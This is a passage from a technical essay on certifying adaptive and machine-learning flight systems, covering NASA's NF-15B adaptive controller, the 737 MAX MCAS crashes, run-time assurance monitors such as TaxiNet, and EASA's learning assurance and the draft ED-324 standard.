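These gains are substantial, and largest where the aircraft needed them most. But the weights did not settle, especially after the larger failures. They kept changing when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre at the −1.50 setting, and one reached its limit. The aircraft then followed the reference model more closely, but the controller had also become more forceful, which reduced a different safety margin and could eventually have made the aircraft's structure vibrate. The learning rule responded only to errors and did not measure stability.

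Bosworth calculated the percentages in the right-hand column by fixing the weights at their average values for the manoeuvre, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. The percentages therefore describe the aircraft at one stage of its learning. After a few more turns, the controller would have had different margins.

The trials simulated failures on one experimental aircraft, so they give little idea of how often adaptation would help or harm an airliner. Bosworth reports elsewhere, reassuringly, that turbulence and sensor noise did not upset the learning, and that only very aggressive pilot inputs caused the monitors to disengage it. According to Burken, Hanson and colleagues in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, adaptation showed promise in the earlier flights for handling destabilising damage but was of little or no benefit when control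 surfaces failed. Their follow-on project set out to improve the networks.

### What learning in flight does to DO-178C

*Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), a study for NASA by Rockwell Collins and Smart Information Flow Technologies, identifies the basic conflict. Certification requires people to specify and verify a system's correct behaviour completely before it operates, but an adaptive controller acquires part of its behaviour afterwards.

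The conflict is clearest in the objectives for testing. A requirements-based test compares the program's output with an expected result, and *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, an earlier NASA report, finds that this method assumes the software does not adapt. On the NF-15B, the correct movement of the control surfaces for a given stick input depended on 23 weights, which in turn depended on everything the aircraft had done since the failure. If each weight could take only ten values, there would be 10²³ combinations, and testing them all at a million per second would take about three billion years.

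*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the DO-178C objectives for an example flight controller. The study, by Honeywell and NASA, does not represent FAA policy. It found no way to group the possible learned states into a manageable number of classes, and no equivalent of structural coverage to show how many of those states the tests had reached. It also found gaps in the tools for proving that the program always finishes its calculations in time.

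They nevertheless concluded that the regulations need no major change. They propose writing requirements for the learning itself. The system must remain stable, converge, not learn from noise and keep every learned value within a stated range. Engineers would then prove mathematically that these properties hold for all the values the system could learn, since testing cannot cover them all.

A small example shows how such a proof works and where it stops. Let e be the error in the aircraft's response and v the distance between a weight and its ideal value. Suppose that, for an input x and positive constants k and G,

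de/dt = −ke + vx and dv/dt = −Gex

Now define V = e²/2 + v²/(2G), which is zero only if both e and v are zero. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = e(−ke + vx) − vex = −ke²

V can never increase, so neither the error nor the weight can grow without limit, whichever of infinitely many possible states the aircraft has learned. But v does not appear in the result, so the proof does not show that the weight ever reaches its ideal value. The NF-15B's weights likewise kept changing while its response improved. The proof also assumes that the first equation describes the aircraft correctly, which is hard to guarantee after damage.

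Writing the right requirements is difficult too. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend dead zones to keep a system from learning from noise. The NF-15B had dead zones, but they stopped the roll network from correcting the oscillation.

If such proofs succeed, the authority could approve a learning rule on the grounds that every controller it can produce is safe, instead of approving one controller that testers have examined. This would change the structure of the safety argument even if the regulations kept their present wording, so learning in flight contradicts premise (D) itself. Rushby (2008) reached a similar view in *Runtime Certification*, arguing that certifiers expect to examine software in its final form and that systems which change their functions while running call for an overhaul of the basic framework.

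### How the authorities treat learning systems

The FAA warns that a learning system may get worse as it adapts, or may learn something that is false or applies only to a temporary situation. New regulations might require active monitoring or recurrent certification, but the FAA has not worked out either.

Recurrent certification could not require a new approval for every version of a controller that changes 80 times a second. If the aircraft stored what it had learned and applied it only after an inspection, the approved design would be fixed between inspections and premise (D) would still hold. But such an aircraft could not adapt to a control surface that jammed ten minutes earlier, as the NF-15B system was meant to do. In another paper, Rushby raises the possibility, which he calls provocative, that the aircraft would carry out the analysis itself and be certified "just-in-time".

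In Europe, EASA (2026) asked for comments by 12 August on the proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI. The announced additions include reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and advanced automation that may operate with no person present. EASA did not mention systems that keep learning in service in the announcement. Reinforcement learning does not require learning in service, since a developer can train a controller in a simulator and freeze it before applying for approval.

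## Pilots and monitors as safeguards

Some errors will reach service no matter how carefully developers test and update a system. Premise (E) is that a pilot or an independent system catches them, and that a named designer is accountable for the design.

This premise affects how much evidence an applicant needs, because the severity of a failure condition depends partly on what the crew can do about it. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hazard assessment in which engineers consider whether the crew will be told of each failure and how they could limit its effects. If a pilot will notice an error and correct it, the failure condition is less severe, the DAL is lower, and the applicant has fewer objectives to meet. This is why the airport sign detector's DAL depended on the pilot's role.

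Suppose a fault will destroy the aircraft unless the crew corrects it. If the fault occurs λ times per flight hour and the crew fails to correct it in a fraction q of cases, it causes λq accidents per hour. If engineers class the fault as major, λ can be as high as 10⁻⁵. Keeping the accident rate to 10⁻⁹ per hour would then require crews to fail in no more than 1 in 10,000 cases. A joint FAA and industry study found in 2002 that no method existed for evaluating the probability of human error with a particular design, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board.

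### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The software involved, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), used no machine learning, only fixed rules that a programmer could write in a few lines. The accidents therefore show that premise (E) can fail by itself.

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). MCAS countered this by moving the stabilizer, the adjustable horizontal part of the tail, to bring the nose down. It activated when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the reading from either of the two angle-of-attack sensors exceeded a threshold, so one faulty sensor could trigger it. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the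 reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

Boeing classed unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as major. The classification relied on four assumptions about the crew:

- Pilots readily recognise the unwanted movement and can override it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Overriding it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to remove the extra force on the controls.
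- Trained crews follow the memorised procedure for the failure.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and the NTSB found them consistent with FAA regulations and guidance. Boeing also tested pilots' responses in a flight simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control forces increase. But the engineers did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause this movement, so the pilots did not experience the fault's other effects.

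On the real flights, the faulty sensor also activated the stick shaker, which shakes the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The table compares the two accident flights with an earlier flight on which the Lion Air aircraft had the same problem.

| Flight | Difference between the sensors | Crew response | Outcome |
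|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | About 20° | Countered several movements, then switched off the electric trim | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, but not the last few fully | 189 people killed |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Switched off the electric trim while the stabilizer was still holding the nose down | 157 people killed |

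The Ethiopian crew discussed the correct switches and apparently used them, but they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two short electric trim inputs, which suggests that the switches were on again. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

The NTSB found that the crews' responses differed on all three flights and did not match Boeing's assumptions. It relied on preliminary accident reports and acknowledged that training, experience and system design also affect how pilots respond. Its criticism of the simulator tests does not depend on those details, because Boeing had not evaluated how the combined alerts might affect the pilots. Three flights are too few to estimate q, but the assumption was clearly optimistic. If crews failed only once in 10,000 cases, two accidents would normally take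 about 20,000 sensor faults. At the maximum rate allowed for a major failure condition, that many faults would take 2 billion flight hours.

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Under two of them, the FAA would require Boeing and every other manufacturer of large aeroplanes certified in the United States to re-examine safety assessments that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly to uncommanded control movements. The manufacturers would have to consider all the alerts that could appear and improve the design, procedures or training where necessary. In a third, the NTSB asked the FAA to notify foreign authorities. In the remaining four, it called for better methods of testing assumptions about pilots, for displays that show crews which action is most urgent, and for rules requiring both.

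### What a learned component adds

The FAA wants problems between people and automation treated as human-factors problems, unless AI introduces risks that other automation might not. So a pilot's failure to catch a neural network's error does not by itself show that machine learning has broken the aviation safety paradigm.

One such risk is that a network's errors can look plausible. The Ethiopian aircraft's faulty sensor showed an angle of 74.5°, which a simple range check could have rejected. If a network places an aircraft three metres left of the centreline when it is three metres right of it, the value is within the normal range and a range check would not reject it.

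Paul and colleagues examined networks that estimate an aircraft's sideways position and heading on the runway from simulated camera images. A network trained only on morning images had a squared error about 45 times as large at night as in the morning. Training on all conditions helped, but the error at night was still four to six times as large as at other times. In every case the network output only the two estimates, with no indication that they were less accurate at night.

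The pilot also has no list of modes to learn. After the Lion Air accident, the FAA could describe the effects of a faulty sensor in the flight manual and tell crews to leave the electric trim switched off. This did not prevent the Ethiopian accident, but the information was available. If a runway detector fails in low sun on wet concrete, the manual can warn of this only after someone has discovered it. A warning such as "may be less accurate in unusual light" would not tell a pilot when to take over.

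Pilots may also rely on a system too much or too little, a risk that EASA lists among the challenges of AI. A pilot has little reason to carefully check a system that has been right 10,000 times, but may ignore a correct warning from one that has made a few obvious mistakes. Conventional automation can already cause both problems, so a learned component may worsen them rather than create them. Pilots find it harder to adjust their reliance when they don't know which conditions cause the errors.

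EASA classifies AI systems by the role of the person using them.

| Level | Role of the AI system | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information automatically, with no link to a decision | Does not interact with it directly |
| 1 | Assists with information, analysis or decisions | Makes the decision |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically, in cooperation with people | Oversees it |
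| 3 | Operates automatically | Intervenes little or not at all in real time |

These levels are separate from the DALs, and being able to override a system does not necessarily make its failures less severe. Paul and colleagues consider a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway after touchdown, at Level 2, where a person can override it, and at Level 3, where nobody can. They assign DAL A to both versions because a failure of either could be catastrophic. An aircraft rolling at 130 knots and pointing 3° away from the centreline drifts sideways at 3.5 metres per second. If the pilot needs three seconds to react, the aircraft will have drifted more than 10 metres, almost halfway from the centre to the edge of a 45-metre-wide runway.

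MCAS was not AI, but the division of work between it and the pilots resembled Level 2. EASA advises that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and this would have applied to MCAS. EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, which Boeing's simulator tests did not establish.

The FAA and EASA describe the relationship between pilots and AI differently. EASA's guidance for Level 2 includes the concept of "human-AI teaming". Under its "Avoid Personification" principle, the FAA treats AI as an algorithm or computer that cannot be a copilot or crew member. It can perform autopilot functions, but a pilot cannot reason or negotiate with it, and its malfunctions are unlike a person's mistakes. The FAA also avoids speaking of trust in AI.

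Under the same principle, the people who design and maintain the AI remain accountable for it unless the law provides otherwise. If the designer relies on the pilot for a task, such as noticing a wrong position, the designer also has to show that a pilot can do it. The designer therefore has to know enough about the network's errors to test pilots on realistic ones, and some of those errors may still be undiscovered. This part of premise (E) does not require anyone to explain the network's weights.

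### How run-time assurance works

An automatic monitor can take over the job of noticing errors. In a run-time assurance system, four things happen:

1. An untrusted function, such as a neural network, controls the aircraft or supplies information.
2. A trusted monitor continuously compares the function's output, or the aircraft's resulting behaviour, with a limit.
3. If the limit is reached, a trusted switch disconnects the function.
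4. A trusted backup takes over and keeps the aircraft safe, perhaps with lower performance.

Control engineers proposed this arrangement in 1998 under the name "simplex architecture". In 2017 the standards organisation ASTM International issued a standard for it, F3269, which covered uncrewed aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), refers to aircraft systems in general and presents run-time assurance as an alternative to assurance at design time.

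In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the revision, which was then still a draft. The monitor, switch and backup must have the same assurance level as the function they protect, so if a network performs a Level A function, all three must meet Level A. In a fault tree, an "and" gate joins the network's error and the protection's failure, because an accident requires both. Nobody can reliably estimate how often the network will be wrong, so the cautious choice is to assume that it always is, with a probability of 1. The protection alone then has to meet the limit on the probability of an accident.

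The draft also required a suitable monitor and backup wherever the function operates. If either is missing, the designers must develop one or prohibit operation there. For example, if a monitor needs GPS, the network may not be used in an area without GPS unless another monitor works there.

Designers also have to decide when the network may take control again. If the switch disconnects the network at three metres from the centreline and reconnects it at 2.99 metres, control may switch back and forth many times a second. Reconnecting the network only at one metre would avoid this.

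The main argument for run-time assurance is that the established tools still work on the parts that keep the aircraft safe. Engineers can write requirements for the monitor and backup, trace their code, measure structural coverage and prove some of their properties. They must show that unintended behaviour in the network cannot make the aircraft unsafe, but they do not have to show that the network contains none. Developers could also retrain the network more easily. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) reports that one goal of the ASTM standard is to let developers of uncrewed aircraft change the complex function without having the whole vehicle certified again.

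MCAS had no automatic monitor of this kind to stop it when a sensor was wrong. A simple monitor would have compared the two angle-of-attack sensors and switched MCAS off if they disagreed by more than a few degrees, much as the landing-gear computer compares its altimeters. The crew would have had to fly without MCAS, but a false reading would not have repeatedly moved the stabilizer.

### TaxiNet

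In Boeing's experimental TaxiNet system, a neural network uses camera images to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a runway or taxiway. Software uses this estimate to steer the aircraft. One way to make the system safer is to improve the network. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* describes a toolkit that searches runway scenarios for failures, helps engineers find their causes and retrains the network.

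Collins Aerospace took the other approach and built run-time assurance around the network. The work was part of a programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal lists Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota as partners. The system had to keep the aircraft on the pavement without stopping it unnecessarily on the runway. Cofer describes four monitors.

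| Monitor | What it does | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Calculates the distance from the centreline from GPS velocity | Whenever it is available and accurate enough |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is missing or less accurate, and to correct the GPS estimate |
| Inertial | Calculates the distance from measured accelerations | When GPS and computer vision are both unavailable |
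| Network confidence | Checks whether the camera image resembles the training data | To decide whether normal operation can resume |

The monitors are used together because their errors grow in different ways. If an inertial sensor's reading is off by a constant 0.01 metres per second squared, the position estimate is off by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 18 metres after a minute. The inertial monitor can therefore cover only a short interruption, starting from the best estimate from GPS or computer vision.

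A selector chooses the monitor with the highest confidence, and another component then commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt. The team generated both components from formal specifications, with a proof that they are correct.

An example with invented numbers shows why the slow command is useful. An aircraft is pointing 5° away from the centreline, and its wheels will leave the pavement if it drifts more than eight metres to the side. The monitor's estimate may be wrong by two metres. The brakes take one second to respond and then slow the aircraft by two metres per second every second.

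| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Sideways drift while stopping | Monitor must halt the aircraft at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres per second | 35 metres | 3 metres | 3 metres from the centreline |
| 5 metres per second | 11 metres | 1 metre | 5 metres from the centreline |

At the lower speed, the aircraft can drift two metres farther before it has to stop. Slowing down also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and for the monitors' outputs to become more certain.

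To test the system, the Collins team deliberately used badly trained networks. At four in the afternoon they ran one trained only on morning images, and at noon they ran one trained only on afternoon images. The monitors kept the aircraft safe by slowing or halting it. Cofer does not report the number of runs, the rate of false alarms or the share of errors caught. The results show that the arrangement can work against a known defect, but not how reliably it would work in service.

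*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes how Collins later applied the same idea to collision avoidance. A neural network and a conventional planner each propose a route around another aircraft. Trusted software predicts where both routes would lead, compares them with the other aircraft's expected path and selects one. The team again included a deliberately defective network. A separate formal analysis found a real defect in Boeing's network, which did not turn away from an approaching aircraft at the minimum distance. A monitor that predicts the two flight paths could catch this even if the developers had never found it.

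### Where monitors stop helping

Cofer asked in 2020 whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they probably can, because GPS or inertial measurements can supply the position without the camera. The computer vision monitor is less independent because, although it uses conventional software, low sun on wet concrete could hide the painted line from both it and the network.

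A network that recognises objects is harder to check. If a camera system detects no aircraft ahead, a monitor needs radar, a radio signal or some other source to verify this. The network is most useful when no such source exists, for example when the other aircraft carries no transmitter. A second, similar network could serve as a comparison, but it may make the same mistakes.

Some developers have the network estimate its own uncertainty. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) reports estimates that are well calibrated and precise to less than a pixel, and proposes using them to detect faults. Good calibration means that if a network's errors follow a bell curve and it reports a standard deviation of half a pixel, about 68% of its errors should be smaller than half a pixel. Such estimates help a monitor reject blurred or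 ambiguous images. But the uncertainty estimate comes from the same model as the answer, and developers check its calibration on a sample of images. In unfamiliar conditions, the network could therefore give a wrong answer with a small uncertainty.

Monitors also raise false alarms. A monitor that checks the position ten times a second makes 3,000 checks during a five-minute taxi. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the monitor will interrupt about 26% of taxi operations. For it to interrupt only one in 1,000, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 3 million checks. Engineers can reduce false alarms by loosening the limit, but then the backup has less time and space to act.

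An aircraft that stops without reason on a runway may be in the path of another that is landing. Even where stopping is safe, frequent interruptions remove the benefit of the network, and crews may start to ignore the monitor. If the monitor raises 100 false alarms for every real one, a pilot who assumes an alarm is false will be right 99% of the time.

A taxiing aircraft can stop, and an aircraft on approach can usually climb away and try again, but some functions have no safe backup. In the runway-alignment system that Paul and colleagues assess, both losing the steering and steering wrongly are catastrophic, so switching off a faulty network helps only if another trusted system can steer. An adaptive controller for damaged aircraft has a similar weakness if its backup is the ordinary controller, because the damage may have made that controller inadequate.

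*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA-sponsored report, lists run-time assurance and contingency management among the ways to reduce the risks of AI. It recommends new standards for AI and further research on real-time monitoring and on how people and AI interact. It concludes that safety assurance and certification still need significant advances, which suggests that monitors are not yet a general solution.

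### When a simple check is enough

The safety argument for the TaxiNet system has the same structure as the one for landing gear. The requirements specify how far the aircraft may drift, the monitor and backup meet their requirements, and the hardware fails rarely enough. The network's error rate affects how often the aircraft stops, but not the argument that it will stay on the pavement. The paradigm therefore still fully applies where engineers can build a simple trusted check and a safe backup, even if nobody can trace or explain the network.

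| Function | Independent check | Safe backup |
|---|---|---|
| Steering while taxiing | Position from GPS or inertial sensors | Slow down or stop |
| Avoiding aircraft that broadcast their position | Predicted flight paths | Conventional avoidance planner |
| Camera-guided approach to a runway with a radio beam | The radio beam | Climb away |
| Detecting aircraft that carry no transmitter | Radar, if fitted | Depends on how late the system detects the aircraft |
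| Steering after touchdown without a pilot | A trusted measurement of position | Another system that can steer |

A pilot can also provide the check, as with the cruise-altitude adviser, where the crew have time to consider a suggestion before following it. For faster functions, the designer would need the kind of evidence the NTSB asked for, from tests in which pilots face the actual errors and every alert that would accompany them. If a camera is the only source of information and the pilot has no time to judge its output, premise (E) fails and the aircraft's safety depends on the network itself.

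## The replacement frameworks and their limits

When neither a pilot nor a monitor can catch a network's errors, the applicant has to show that the network is good enough. EASA, the FAA and the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee are working on ways to do this, and each wants evidence that DO-178C does not require. That evidence might support the existing safety argument or require a different one.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

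EASA calls its method learning assurance. The definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, starts much like the one for development assurance, with planned and systematic work that must show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The trained model must also meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise well enough and be robust. Finding errors through planned work is premise (C) applied to training, but a specified level of performance usually means an error rate.

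In their first joint project, EASA and Daedalean turned the V of ordinary system development into a W, which EASA expected to be key to approving machine learning. In the W, engineers work down from the requirements to the data and training, then up as they verify the trained model. They go down again to write the software and build the hardware, and up again to test the installed system. EASA and Daedalean had examined every step of the W by the end of their second project, according to a company announcement in AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021).

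Suppose a company is developing a camera system that warns pilots of other aircraft. Its ML constituent is Level C.

1. Requirements. The engineers decide what the constituent must do, for instance detect a light aircraft 1,500 metres away in 99% of daylight encounters. They define its ODD and its architecture, which includes a step that shrinks each image and a step that ignores objects seen in only one frame. They also check that the requirements are the right ones. Two aircraft that approach head-on at 60 metres per second each will cover 1,500 metres in 12.5 seconds, so the pilots have to be able to see the warning and turn within that time.
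2. Data management. The team specifies the quality of the data, collects and labels images, and divides them into training, validation and test sets. It then verifies the data against the specification.
3. Training. The engineers choose a type of network, train it and tune it. They record the tools and settings they used, so that they can reconstruct the model later.
4. Model verification. They measure the trained model's performance on images it has not seen and test its response to noise and unusual conditions.
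5. Implementation. Programmers convert the model into code for the aircraft's computer, and hardware engineers may build part of it into a chip. They follow DO-178C and DO-254 as usual.
6. Integration. The team checks that the installed model matches the trained one, tests the whole system against its requirements and completes the safety assessment.

Verifying the data separately can reveal mistakes that no test of the network would find. Suppose the labels come from the GPS positions of both aircraft, and the camera's recorded mounting angle is off by one degree, so that every label is one degree too far to the right. The network learns this shift and still scores well, because the test labels contain it too. In service it would place an aircraft 1,500 metres away about 26 metres from its true position.

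Mistakes in the training software matter less. EASA requires applicants to qualify their training tools (show that the tools are trustworthy) only if they want credit for the training process itself. It prefers them to rely on that process as little as possible and concentrate on the finished model. More generally, EASA accepts that an AI tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

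### Comparing the installed model with the trained one

Storing a network's weights with fewer digits can change its outputs. Eight bits per weight, for example, allow 256 values between −1 and 1, so rounding moves a weight by up to 0.004. In a unit with 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, random rounding errors would typically change the weighted sum by about 0.07, but errors all in the same direction could change it by almost 4. If the system reports an aircraft when the network's score exceeds 0.5, an aircraft that scored 0.51 on the development computer may go unreported in flight.

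According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, testing individual software or hardware items cannot verify that the complete network matches the one the team trained. Programmers test their code against the model description they received, which may already contain the rounded weights, and chip designers do the same for their part. Both parts can pass every test even if the complete network gives different answers from the trained one, so engineers have to compare the two networks after integrating the software and hardware.

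Engineers have to compare the converted network's answers with the original's image by image, because the converted network can make new errors even if its error rate is similar, as a retrained network can. EASA wants applicants to document every conversion between the training computer and the aircraft and to show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. If the supplier later changes the processor, the earlier approval does not automatically carry over, and an impact analysis determines which objectives the team has to meet again.

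This comparison is a new tool within the old paradigm. The trained network gives the expected output for any image, just as the conventional algorithm did for the cruise-altitude adviser, so engineers can still claim that the program does what its design describes. Learning assurance departs from the old argument earlier in the W, where engineers have to show that the trained network is itself a good design. For an image network, they can do so only by measuring how often it is wrong in the conditions they sampled.

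### ED-324 between the existing standards

The joint committee is turning the W into an industry standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. The new standard fits between the standard for whole systems, ARP4754B, and the standards for software and hardware, DO-178C and DO-254, all of which stay in force. Bezzecchi and colleagues compare it to DO-297, which adds a similar layer for aircraft computers that several functions share.

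For the traffic detector, the engineers would use ARP4754B and its companion on safety assessment to identify the hazards and assign Level C. They would follow ED-324 to get from the constituent's requirements to a verified model, and DO-178C to get from the model to the code. They would then return to ARP4754B to test the system. Ordinary trace links would run from the aircraft down to the constituent's requirements, and from the model description down to the code. Between the requirements and the model, data and measurements would replace the links.

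According to SAE International and EUROCAE, a constituent can contain several items, such as a chip that runs the network and a program that prepares the images. It can also be part of one item, such as a small network inside a larger program.

To keep the system-level standards unchanged, the committee has to fit a network that is sometimes wrong into a process that treats software as free of serious errors. Its presentation describes a deployed model as software that is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". A traffic detector that misses 1% of aircraft is therefore correct if its requirement allows that miss rate, and an evaluator can still give a yes-or-no answer, as for any other program.

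But the pilots will still encounter aircraft that the detector misses, so the system's safety assessment has to include the 1%, as Pai's fault tree did for the sign detector. Bezzecchi and colleagues acknowledge that the assessment will need special interpretations for machine learning. ED-324 therefore keeps the existing documents but changes the argument that connects them.

The first issue of ED-324 also leaves out human factors and information security. The traffic detector may be Level C partly because pilots are expected to keep looking out of the window. An applicant could follow ED-324 completely without testing whether pilots do this, and would need other guidance for that.

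### Publication and criticism

ED-324 had not been published by early October 2026. SAE's first ballot on the draft, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited public comments from 1 August to mid-September 2025. The committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June, but in June EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 among the standards under development. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

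The committee now aims to publish its use cases, which will give applicants worked examples, in June 2027 instead of the second quarter of 2026. It has set the same target date for a report on reinforcement learning, which the first issue does not cover.

Both authorities have reservations about the draft. EASA is mainly worried about the schedule, because it wants to use the standard in its own rulemaking. It will recognise ED-324 only if the standard covers air traffic systems as well as aircraft, addresses the constituent from end to end and reflects practices from a wide range of companies. The FAA objects to the draft's emphasis on process over the finished model.

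When the committee presented the draft at an FAA meeting in August 2025, it did not answer this objection directly, but described its approach as performance-based, with system-level requirements that guide the model's performance as well as the data and the process. EUROCAE (2026) reports that speakers from Airbus, Thales, Collins Aerospace, the Spanish company Anzen and EASA agreed at a symposium in April 2026 that ED-324 suits the data-driven nature of AI and maintains aviation's high level of safety. Their agreement is weak evidence that the FAA's objection has been met, because the Airbus speaker is one of the working group's two chairs and nobody from the FAA was on the panel.

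### Why the first issue stops at Level C

Applicants may use the first issue of ED-324 only for constituents at Levels C and D. The committee, which includes the authorities, has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B. EASA set the same limit in its own guidance and will at first accept only models trained offline by supervised learning. Like the FAA in the cruise-altitude project, EASA does not let an applicant lower a network's level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

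The limit applies to the item, not to the aircraft function. Under the existing rules, engineers can give an item a lower assurance level if an independent part of the system protects against its errors. A Level A steering function could therefore contain a Level C network, as long as a Level A monitor and backup keep the aircraft on the runway. The limit thus pushes developers of critical functions towards run-time assurance.

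EASA says the limit exists because the industry has little operational experience with machine learning and lacks accepted assurance techniques. The committee likewise describes the limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. If inexperience were the only problem, the limit would loosen as aircraft with Level C networks accumulated flying hours.

The fleet of 1,000 airliners in the earlier example flies 3 million hours a year. If authorities relied on flight hours alone, the 3/n rule would require the fleet to fly with the same network for ten years without a dangerous error to support the Level B limit, and for 1,000 years to support the Level A limit.

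Ordinary software reached Level A without such a record for each program, because the authorities had come to trust the development process. Learning assurance could earn trust in the same way, but that will be harder, because the authority cannot treat a process as a guarantee against errors when the evidence from that process shows how many remain.

The boundary also depends only on the consequences of an error, not on the available evidence. A small collision-avoidance network might have a formal proof covering its whole range of inputs, while a runway detector has only test results from a sample of images. Both could use ED-324 at Level C and neither could at Level B, even though the proof might justify approving the collision-avoidance network there. The limit makes sense as a precaution. It shows that the committee has no general method for all learned functions above Level C, but the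 old paradigm might still work for some of them.

### New European rules and American issue papers

EASA is writing its framework into law. It began with concept papers, which tell applicants what evidence they should expect to provide. In March 2024 it published Issue 2, which covers AI that assists people or works with them. EASA calls its objectives usable but not definitive, and can apply them to a particular aircraft through a Certification Review Item, the European counterpart of an FAA issue paper. A chapter on proportionality explains how to adapt the objectives to each application.

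The next step was NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that EASA published on 10 November 2025. It responds to the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI in many industries and, through Article 108, extends them to aviation law. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's plan for this rulemaking, uses Issue 2 of the concept paper as the basis. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* explains that it introduces general, technology-neutral requirements instead of modifying the existing aviation rules one by one.

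These requirements still need a link to the rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other fields. EASA planned to provide it in a second proposal in 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The comment period for the November proposal closed in March. EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described the project in September 2026.

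EASA released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, and describes it as the last in its current roadmap. Besides reinforcement learning and advanced automation, it covers symbolic AI, in which programs reason with explicit rules and facts. EASA had noted in Issue 2 that some applicants were returning to this kind of knowledge-based AI because of aviation's safety standards. These applicants avoid the problem with premise (A), because people can read such a program's rules and compare them with its requirements.

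The FAA has no comparable set of objectives. It held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023 and published its roadmap in 2024. It now settles questions one project at a time through issue papers, such as the one for the cruise-altitude adviser. It wants to gain experience first in lower-risk settings, such as drones, experimental aircraft and cargo flights, and write general guidance later.

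This route lets applicants fit the evidence to the function. An applicant with a reference algorithm can compare the model against it, which would be impossible for a runway detector. But each issue paper addresses only one applicant's question, so the next applicant may not know how much evidence will be enough. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that both authorities publish more detailed papers for common uses.

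The authorities also disagree about whether the existing regulations are adequate. The FAA expects them to be, at least for frozen models. The UK Civil Aviation Authority found some of the regulations for small aeroplanes inadequate when it consulted on a special condition for machine learning, which draws on EASA's framework. One of these is CS 23.2510, the small-aeroplane version of the rule that sets how often a failure may occur according to its severity.

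The FAA's approach departs further from premise (C) than EASA's, although it seems more conservative because it leaves the regulations alone. The FAA demands evidence about the finished model, while EASA is changing the regulations to require a rigorous learning process, which preserves more of the existing reasoning on this point. However, EASA also requires measured performance.

If the two approaches remain separate, a manufacturer may have to prove the same network safe in two different ways. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that this could make machine learning too expensive to use. They suggest that the authorities accept each other's findings under their existing safety agreement and run joint pilot projects. AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) reports that the FAA and EASA agreed in June 2026 to work on harmonising their approval of advanced technologies,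 but the announcement did not describe a common method for machine learning.

### Waiting for the first European approval

In October 2024 Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said the agency's framework would allow it in 2025 to certify an AI system that assists pilots (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Bezzecchi and colleagues also expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

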